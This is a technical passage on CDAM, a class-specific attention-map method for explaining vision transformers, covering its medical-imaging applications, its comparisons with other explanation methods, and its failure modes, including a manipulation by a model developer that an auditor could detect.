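Brocki and colleagues' most detailed application uses computed tomography (CT) scans from the Lung Image Database Consortium, in which up to four annotators marked and rated each nodule. Preprocessing produced 854 image crops of nodules, 443 benign and 411 malignant. The researchers fine-tuned a DINO model to tell the two apart and kept 15 percent of the crops for testing.

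The model classified 85 percent of about 128 test crops correctly, with a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. Always answering "benign" would be right for about 52 percent. Models based on DeiT and DINOv2 reached 89.6 and 90.4 percent in five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once for validation. The researchers tried many settings and chose the best using the same validation results they report. This tends to inflate the figures, so they don't show that DeiT and DINOv2 are better starting points than DINO.

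The attention maps almost always focus on the nodule, whether it is benign or malignant. In the CDAM maps, orange patches push the prediction towards malignancy and blue ones push it away. If the model has a single output, as this description suggests, the map for "benign" would be the same with the colours swapped. The sign would also be easier to interpret than in a model with 1,000 classes, because a higher logit would always mean a higher probability of malignancy.

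A second model predicts eight properties of each nodule that doctors use in diagnosis: subtlety, calcification, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation, texture and diameter. Each output is a number instead of a class, and CDAM uses that number as its target. This gives eight maps of the same nodule:

| Property | Patches with positive scores | Other patches |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | edge of the nodule | body of the nodule negative |
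| Diameter | body of the nodule | background neutral or slightly negative |
| Sphericity | parts of the curved outline | – |
| Spiculation (spikes on the edge) | the spikes, in most cases | body of the nodule mostly low |

The differences make medical sense, and a plain attention map couldn't show them. The negative scores of the nodule's body for "margin" are harder to interpret. The body's content may lower the predicted rating, or the body may only draw attention away from the edge, in which case the competition term would also make its scores negative.

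Brocki and colleagues report mean squared errors of 0.409 for DeiT and 0.35 for DINOv2 on these predictions. How large these errors are depends on the scale of the ratings. If the researchers had rescaled every property to a variance of 1, an error of 0.35 would mean the model explains about 65 percent of the variation. A map can be faithful to a poor prediction, so a doctor would need to know the error for each property before relying on its map.

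The spiculation map also can't show that the malignancy model relies on spikes, because the two predictions come from separately trained models. The idea of predicting biomarkers comes from concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people can name and then base the diagnosis on them. In such a model, the biomarker maps would explain an intermediate step of the diagnosis.

They didn't test the faithfulness of the lung maps, measure how well the maps match the annotators' outlines, or report a test with clinicians. They leave the question of how people use such explanations to future research.

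### How other maps perform on medical images

In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) tested attention maps, Grad-CAM and the 2020 version of relevance propagation on medical images, but not CDAM. They trained ViT-B/16 models to find polyps in the colon, tumours in breast scans, inflammation of the oesophagus, and abnormalities in bone X-rays. For each task they compared four starting points: random weights, ordinary training with labels, DINO, and MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

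Medical experts drew a box around the disease in 50 images per task. The pointing game counts how often a map's highest score falls inside the box. The second measure, overlap, is the Jaccard index between the experts' box and the tightest box around the top 5 percent of the map's scores. These are the results for the DINO models:

| Task | Pointing: Grad-CAM | Attention | Relevance propagation | Overlap: Grad-CAM | Attention | Relevance propagation |
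|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Polyps | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Breast tumours | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Oesophagus | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Bones | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Chung and colleagues recommend attention maps for finding the single most important location and relevance propagation for everything else. The difference in the pointing game is small, since 0.90 against 0.86 means two more hits in 50 images. Relevance propagation leads more consistently in overlap, and Grad-CAM is clearly behind on most tasks.

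The starting weights affected the maps much more than they affected accuracy. On polyps, the models that started from ordinary training, DINO and MAE were all between 99.5 and 99.8 percent accurate, but the attention map's highest score fell inside the box in 36 percent of images with ordinary training, 68 percent with DINO and 96 percent with MAE. A highly accurate model can therefore still produce a map that isn't useful, and this also applies to CDAM because its scores contain the attention weights.

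Chung and colleagues note that boxes around large areas, as in the bone and oesophagus images, make any map look accurate. They also warn that every method can be shown producing accurate or inaccurate maps if the images are chosen to suit. The hammer and zebra examples have the same problem. A more basic limitation is that the boxes show where the disease is, which may not be what the model used. If a model relied on a mark left by the scanner, a correct explanation would highlight the mark and fail the test.

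Grad-CAM did better in two other studies, which measured faithfulness instead. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared it with a version of attention rollout that weights attention by class gradients. On images of blood cells with a DINO model, Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on insertion, where higher is better, and 0.27 on deletion, where lower is better. The rollout method scored 0.45 and 0.36. Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM won on all four architectures, but rollout did better on both measures for the same images with one of them, Swin.

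The breast MRI study in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* is more relevant to CDAM because it includes HiResCAM, which becomes the CDAM formula when applied to the normalised tokens of the last block. When the test removed patches from the attention calculation, HiResCAM had a deletion score of 0.417 (lower is better), compared with 0.512 for a random order and 0.336 for Grad-CAM. When the test painted the patches black instead, HiResCAM scored 0.358, the random order 0.355 and Grad-CAM 0.347, which is too close to rank the methods. These results don't establish how CDAM would do, because HiResCAM's result depends on the layer and the treatment of negative scores, and the classifier was right for only 57 percent of the test images.

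### Use in monitoring software

CDAM is part of Obz AI, a software package for monitoring image classifiers after deployment. *Explain and Monitor Deep Learning Models for Computer Vision using Obz AI* (Chung and Binda, 2025) describes a Python library that sends each image, its prediction and its explanation maps to a web dashboard. The software also flags unusual images, so an engineer can look up the map for a prediction the model may have made on unfamiliar data. For each image, users can store CDAM maps for several classes, alongside attention maps and gradient saliency.

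In the demonstration, a model identifies a golf ball with a probability of 98.6 percent. The patches inside the ball have mostly positive scores, and those outside it have neutral or slightly negative ones. A second demonstration uses the same 854 lung nodules. Neither demonstration includes a study of whether the maps help engineers or doctors notice errors. According to its package description, Obz AI can measure the fidelity and compactness of maps, which would at least let users test CDAM on their own models.

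Neo Christopher Chung and Jakub Binda are two of the three researchers who developed CDAM, so this is not independent adoption. No unrelated group appears to have published a medical system that uses it. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (Liu, Georgescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a similar method, AnyMC3D, a research prototype from the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers. AnyMC3D classifies three-dimensional scans slice by slice. By default, it explains its classifications with the last layer's attention map for each slice, multiplied by the weight the model gives that slice.

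Liu and colleagues also tried three alternatives on a scan with signs of pancreatic cancer. Attention rollout gave the noisiest map. Weighting attention by the gradient of the predicted class made the map more localised, and doing this only in the last layer gave the most focused map. This last variant is close to CDAM's value term. All the maps highlighted the widened pancreatic duct, an important indirect sign of the disease, but they compared the maps by eye and didn't test which one best reflected the model's decision.

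## When does the map mislead?

A CDAM map can mislead even when the program works correctly and the classifier is accurate. A token may carry content from other parts of the photograph. Many networks also store information about the whole image in background patches, which then attract attention. A patch can score close to zero just because the gradient is small. The boundary between orange and blue depends on a zero point that someone could move without changing any prediction. Brocki and colleagues ran their numerical tests on a DINO model, which is unusually free of the background problem, so other models may give worse maps.

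### Tokens that carry content from elsewhere

Brocki and colleagues concede that CDAM doesn't attribute relevance directly to the input, because late tokens already contain information from other patches. Suppose an early block copies the information "there is a fin nearby" into the token for a patch of water. If the last block uses that information, the map for "tench" colors the water orange, although the evidence is in the fish.

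How serious this is depends on how much a late token still reflects its own patch. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) compared tokens from the final block with patches of the input image. Tokens from the interior of the image most resembled the patch at their own position, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. Residual connections help explain why tokens still resemble their own patches, because they carry most of a patch token's content forward in the second half of the network.

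Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agree about the earlier blocks but found that the last one mixes the tokens thoroughly. They took the classifier head of a ViT-B/16, trained on [CLS], and applied it to single patch tokens from the last block's output. It classified 75.75 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly on average, compared with 84.20 percent for [CLS]. A token from almost any position therefore contained enough information to name the main object. This disagreement matters less for CDAM than for methods that use the network's output tokens, because CDAM uses the tokens that enter the last block, before this mixing.

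Models also differ. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, trained a linear layer to work out a token's position in the grid from the token alone. The table gives results for ordinary output tokens, leaving out the 2 percent with the largest norm (length as a vector):

| Model | Exact position found (%) | Average error (grid squares) | Error when always guessing the centre |
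|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 | 0.67 | 14.15 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 | 1.07 | 14.15 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 | 4.29 | 5.35 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 | 3.87 | 5.35 |

The DINOv2 tokens keep their positions well, while those of DeiT3-M, a model trained with labels, do little better than a guess at the centre. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to training its tokens to predict the content of hidden patches. Brocki and colleagues used the original DINO, which lacks this training, so the result may not carry over to it.

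A network can also keep an image's details without keeping each one in the token for its patch. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a ViT-B/16's output tokens, and the reconstructions preserved fine detail and colour. But these networks have attention layers, so they can collect information about one patch from many tokens.

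A token's CDAM score can mislead even when the token strongly resembles its own patch. These comparisons measure most of the token's content, whereas the score depends on the components that affect one class. If 370 of a water token's 384 components described water and the other 14 described a nearby fin, the token would closely resemble its patch, but its "tench" score could come entirely from those 14.

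One can test a suspicious patch by covering its pixels and running the network again. If the logit falls, the patch's own content matters. If the logit hardly changes, the token may have carried information from elsewhere, or neighbouring patches may have supplied the same evidence. To help separate these two cases, one can cover the fish and check whether the water's score disappears.

### Background patches that store information

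Some tokens keep little information about their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several vision transformers, often in plain background. In the largest DINOv2 model, the spots coincided with tokens that had about ten times the usual norm. These outliers made up 2.37 percent of tokens and typically sat on patches that looked like their neighbours.

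Darcet and colleagues then tested what the outliers contain. A linear model found the correct position for 22.8 percent of outlier tokens and 41.7 percent of ordinary ones. But a classifier given a single token identified the type of aircraft correctly 79.1 percent of the time from an outlier and 17.1 percent of the time from an ordinary token. They propose that the network learns which patches are redundant and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

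This is a particular problem for CDAM because its score is high when a token receives much attention and contains evidence for the class. A token in an empty patch of sky could meet both conditions if it stored information about an aircraft elsewhere in the photograph. The map would then colour that patch orange for "airliner" because the token is relevant to the class, even though the patch contains no aircraft. Layer normalisation removes the token's unusual length, but not the information it holds or the attention it receives.

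Making the map specific to a class therefore doesn't necessarily remove these spots. Bousselham and colleagues argue that such tokens have gradients close to zero. That may be true of some, but the aircraft result shows that others carry a great deal of class information.

#### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues address this by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch and give the network somewhere else to store this information. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four in their main experiments. Registers raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3 to 84.8 percent. They also raised the score of LOST, a program that finds objects using a network's tokens, from 35.3 to 55.4 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs.

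A CDAM map leaves out the registers' scores, which makes it look cleaner but may omit some of the evidence. If the registers' scores add up to 3 and the patches' scores to 2, a reader who sees only the patches gets a poor idea of what the last block used. Printing the registers' scores beside the map would show what it omits.

Hanna and Borth's model has one [CLS] token per class, and they added a register for a similar reason, to keep general context out of the class-specific attention. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a different change, giving [CLS] and the patches some separate layers but still letting them exchange information through attention. It found that self-attention makes the two kinds of token much more alike, even though they have different jobs.

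#### Which models have the problem?

Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, and none in the original DINO. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that DINO is an exception but found outliers in several small models, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B. Choosing a small model therefore doesn't guarantee a clean map.

They also found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps that didn't coincide with tokens of unusual norm. A program that removes only large-norm tokens would miss these spots, so it is safer to inspect the attention map as well and to be suspicious of CDAM scores in isolated background patches with very high attention.

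Brocki and colleagues note that the quality of a CDAM depends strongly on the quality of the attention map. But neither the original DINO nor their DINOv2 model, which had registers, would show how CDAM behaves when storage tokens dominate the attention.

#### Adding registers to an existing model

Retraining a large model just to get better maps takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025) found a way to avoid it by tracing how the outliers arise. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in one of the two-layer networks were consistently very active at the outlier positions. The researchers could move the outliers to any patches they chose, including patches that formed a heart, by changing where such neurons were active.

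Jiang and colleagues then moved the outliers into an extra, untrained token that started as a vector of zeros. The attention maps became about as clean as those of a model trained with registers, and the OpenCLIP model's accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. When they switched the neurons off instead, accuracy fell by about 20 percent. The network needs the stored information but can keep it outside the background patches.

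In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) add registers to a copy of the network and briefly train it to reproduce cleaned-up outputs of the original, keeping most of its weights fixed. This avoids full retraining, but the copy is a new network, so a map of it doesn't necessarily explain a past decision by the original.

*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) also argues that tokens that attract a lot of attention often take part in structured computation and are not merely artefacts. Removing a bright spot from the finished map would therefore hide part of how the network works. It is more honest to move the stored information to an extra token and report that token's score separately.

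### Attention that drifts into the background

Attention can be a misleading map even in a very small model. In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to send only the useful parts of a photograph over a network connection, so they needed to know which patches mattered. They report that last-layer attention in DeiT-Tiny, which has 5.7 million parameters, often favours regions outside the object.

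In Im and colleagues' example of a polecat, attention looks noisy in the early layers, concentrates on the animal in the middle layers, and drifts towards parts of the background in the final layers. They suggest that token mixing causes this drift, since a background token may contain information about the animal by then. They don't test this against the other possibility, that the network uses some background patches to store information.

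A CDAM map of such a model could leave much of the animal blank. The middle layers may have used the animal's patches heavily, but CDAM would give those patches low scores if the last layer no longer attended to them.

However, attention to the background is not always a mistake. Attention rollout produced maps that followed the object better, but in earlier work cited by Im and colleagues, last-layer attention was the better guide to which patches to send, except when only a small fraction was sent. Ghiasi and colleagues found that vision transformers recognise objects from the background alone better than convolutional networks do. So if a map colours the water beside a fish orange, the classifier may be using the water as evidence.

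To address this, Im and colleagues apply rollout only to layers 7 to 12, which leaves out the noisy early layers but includes the middle ones. The patches selected this way were better than those selected with last-layer attention or full rollout. The method doesn't depend on the class, so it can't replace CDAM, but the result supports the idea of extending CDAM to several late blocks.

### Near-zero scores that hide something

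Patches with almost no attention get scores near zero. This keeps the map uncluttered, but a blank patch may still have affected the logit through earlier layers, or may affect it if another patch changes.

#### Evidence that arrived earlier

In the ninth block, [CLS] can collect information from the patches that show a fish. The residual connections can carry that information forward, even if [CLS] gives those patches attention near zero in the twelfth block. Covering the fish would then lower the "tench" logit, although its patches have scores near zero in the map.

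Ghiasi and colleagues' results suggest that a network doesn't have to collect its evidence this way. They prevented the patches of a ViT-B/16 from exchanging information with [CLS] in the first eleven blocks, and gave [CLS] the same value for every image just before the twelfth. The network still classified 78.61 percent of photographs correctly, so the last block alone can collect most of the necessary information. In normal use, though, [CLS] seems to build up its summary over several blocks, since Raghu and colleagues found that it receives large new contributions throughout the second half of the network.

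Maps that combine several layers can include such earlier contributions. Another test is to replace the [CLS] token that enters the last block with a fixed value and measure how far the logit falls. A large fall would mean the CDAM map leaves out much of the explanation.

#### Saturated softmax

Softmax is saturated when one token has nearly all the attention. Small changes to the attention scores then hardly affect the weights, so the gradient contains little information about what a large change would do.

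Suppose a photograph has only two patches, a cat with an attention score of 10 and a dog with a score of 4. Their support for "cat" is 2 and −3, and the logit is the average support, weighted by attention. The cat gets 99.75 percent of the attention, and the logit is 1.99. In the table, "effect" means how far the logit falls when one removes the patch from the last attention layer. The Integrated CDAM scores assume that there are no biases and that the [CLS] token shrinks together with the patches:

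| Patch | Attention | CDAM | Integrated CDAM | Effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat | 0.9975 | 2.12 | 2.46 | 4.99 |
| Dog | 0.0025 | −0.06 | −1.02 | −0.01 |

CDAM gives the cat a score less than half its actual effect on the logit. The gradient is computed while the dog receives almost no attention. If the cat were removed, all the attention would go to the dog and the logit would fall to −3. The map also shows the dog as nearly neutral, although the dog's content is strong evidence against "cat".

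Saturation can also make a score too high. If the second patch showed another part of the cat and had a support of 2, the first patch would still have a CDAM score of about 2. But removing the first patch wouldn't change the logit, because the second patch would take its place.

Integrated CDAM reveals the dog because attention is more evenly spread while the tokens are small. But its score of −1.02 poorly predicts the effect of removing only the dog, which would raise the logit by just 0.01. Plain CDAM predicts that effect more accurately, while Integrated CDAM is better at showing that the photograph contains hidden evidence against the class.

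A token's effect can be measured without gradients by removing it from the last attention layer and recalculating the logit. Repeating this for each token takes little computation because the other tokens' keys and values stay the same, so only [CLS] has to be recalculated. Finding patches that can replace one another requires removing them in pairs or groups. The resulting map would still not show what happened in earlier blocks.

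### A zero point that depends on bookkeeping

Whether a patch appears orange or blue depends on CDAM's baseline, a vector of zeros in place of the normalised token. In two networks with identical predictions, the zero vector can sit at a different position relative to the tokens. The earlier example showed this with an added constant vector, and an ordinary vision transformer already contains such a constant.

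After standardising a token to $\hat{x}_i$, layer normalisation multiplies each component by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$, so that $T_i = \gamma \odot \hat{x}_i + \beta$, where $\odot$ means multiplication component by component. The query, key and value projections each multiply the result by a matrix $W$ and add a bias $a$. One can move the offset into that bias:

$$W T_i + a = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x}_i) + (W\beta + a),$$

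$$S'_{i,c} = \sum_j (T_{ij} - \beta_j)\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}} = S_{i,c} - \sum_j \beta_j\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}.$$

In the first line, the projections return the same queries, keys and values, so every logit stays the same. In the second, the CDAM score still changes because the method now multiplies the gradient by a token without the offset.

The earlier example token has components of 2, −1 and 0.5 and "tench" gradients of 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, so its score is 1.1. If the offset were 3, −2 and 0.5, moving it would leave components of −1, 1 and 0, and the score would be −0.7. The patch would change from orange to blue even though the network would behave exactly as before.

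The change follows a pattern across patches. In a network with one attention head, moving the offset adds or subtracts a copy of the plain attention map, scaled by an amount that depends on the class, and also changes the competition term.

The zero vector doesn't naturally represent an empty patch either. Before applying its scale and offset, layer normalisation gives nearly every token the same length, so a photograph would not normally produce a token of zeros. Brocki and colleagues use this baseline for Integrated CDAM too, so averaging gradients along the path doesn't solve the problem.

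A better choice may be an average token $b$ from many photographs:

$$S^{b}_{i,c} = \sum_j (T_{ij} - b_j)\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}.$$

Moving the offset into the biases changes $T_i$ and $b$ by the same amount, so their difference and the score stay the same. The score then estimates the effect of replacing this token with an average one. Someone still has to choose which images to average, and lung scans would give a different zero from ImageNet photographs, so a caption should name the baseline. If a patch changes colour between two reasonable baselines, its sign is unreliable.

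### Models that average their patches

CDAM's connection to [CLS] attention depends on the classifier head taking only the [CLS] token as input. Some transformers, such as Swin and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), have no such token and classify from the average of the last block's patch tokens.

A patch can then reach the logit through every token that attends to it. If $A_{ki}$ is the attention that token $k$ gives to patch $i$, and $u_k$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to what token $k$ receives from the attention layer, the value term for one head becomes

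$$\sum_k A_{ki}\,V_i \cdot u_k.$$

No single row of attention weights can be factored out of this sum. The patch's own query also affects what it collects from others, and its existing content reaches the average directly through the residual connection. That connection branches off before layer normalisation, so the gradient at the normalised tokens leaves out this route. One could still compute the CDAM formula, but the result would be neither a rescaled attention map nor a full account of the patch's influence.

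DINOv2's standard classifier head reads both the [CLS] token and the average of the patch tokens, so even a patch that [CLS] ignores can influence the logit. Tests of different heads by Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that this influence could be large. With the base-size model, a head that read [CLS] and the patch average was right 85.07 percent of the time, while one that read the patch average and the registers, without [CLS], was right 83.44 percent. Anyone who applies CDAM to DINOv2 should therefore check which head the model has.

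For a network that averages its patches, a simpler method may be more suitable. If the final layer normalisation comes before the averaging and the head is linear, the logit is exactly

$$f_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_c \cdot o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the final normalised token of patch $i$ and $N$ is the number of patches. Each term in the sum is the token's exact share of the logit, so no gradient estimate is necessary.

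The drawback is that the tokens of such models may carry less information about their own patches. When Raghu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with averaging instead of [CLS], its final tokens matched their positions much less clearly, and a single token was about as useful for classification as the average of all of them. The map would still calculate each token's relevance exactly, but the token's position would be a weaker guide to which part of the photograph mattered.

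### Use on text

The 2023 version of the CDAM paper says the method applies to all transformers with self-attention, including large language models. But neither that version nor the one published in 2024 includes an experiment on text.

The formula is easiest to apply to BERT, which also has a [CLS] token and feeds normalised tokens to its last attention layer. A CDAM score would show how a word's token affects, for example, the logit for a positive film review. The closest evidence comes from AttCAT, whose results varied between tasks.

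A language model that generates text has no [CLS] token. It predicts the next word from the final state of the last token, so CDAM would use that token in place of [CLS] and the logit of a possible next word in place of the class logit. The last token's own content also reaches the output directly, through the residual connection. CDAM would leave out this contribution, so the map could understate the importance of the last word.

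Language models have a version of the storage problem too. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that these models give excessive attention to a few large-norm tokens, known as attention sinks. If the last layer gives most of its attention to a sink, CDAM could leave nearly all the other words blank, even if earlier layers used them. A test on text should therefore remove words one at a time, compare the effect of each removal with that word's score, and report the scores of any sinks separately.

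### Deliberately manipulated maps

Brocki and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate explanations by making small changes to an image or by adding harmful examples to the training data. They don't test how well CDAM resists either attack. CDAM's dependence on a zero point allows a simpler attack that requires no training and leaves the predictions unchanged.

A model's owner could add a fixed vector $b$ to every normalised token and adjust the next layer's biases to cancel it. In a network with one head, the owner could choose $b$ so that it doesn't affect the keys. Each patch's CDAM score would then change by its attention weight times a number that is the same for every patch.

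In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and a wall, changing that number to 5 would change the CDAM scores for "cat" from 2.60, −1.38 and 0.03 to 5.62, 0.45 and 0.18. The dog would turn from blue to orange, and the map would look more like the plain attention map. A dishonest developer could use this to hide that a classifier treats some feature as evidence against a diagnosis.

The two networks make identical predictions, so comparing those predictions can't reveal the change. An auditor could instead cover parts of the photograph and check whether the logits change as the map implies. Using an average token as the baseline would also defeat this attack, because $b$ would cancel if the auditor computed the average from the altered network.

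Jiang and colleagues' experiments suggest another way to make the map mislead. Someone who can edit a network while it runs can choose which patches attract attention, as the heart-shaped pattern shows. CDAM would probably follow such changes because attention is a factor of its scores, although the researchers didn't test this. Moving an outlier onto a patch also hides the patch's own content from the network. Jiang and colleagues used this effect to protect a model from misleading text placed in an image.

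An attacker without access to the network could try to change the pixels just enough to alter the map but not the predicted class. Smooth CDAM may offer little protection against this, because it adds noise only to the tokens of the last block. If the attack has changed those tokens, Smooth CDAM averages over small variations of the changed tokens. Comparing the map with maps of slightly blurred or cropped copies of the photograph would be a better check, because blurring and cropping also affect the calculations in the earlier blocks.
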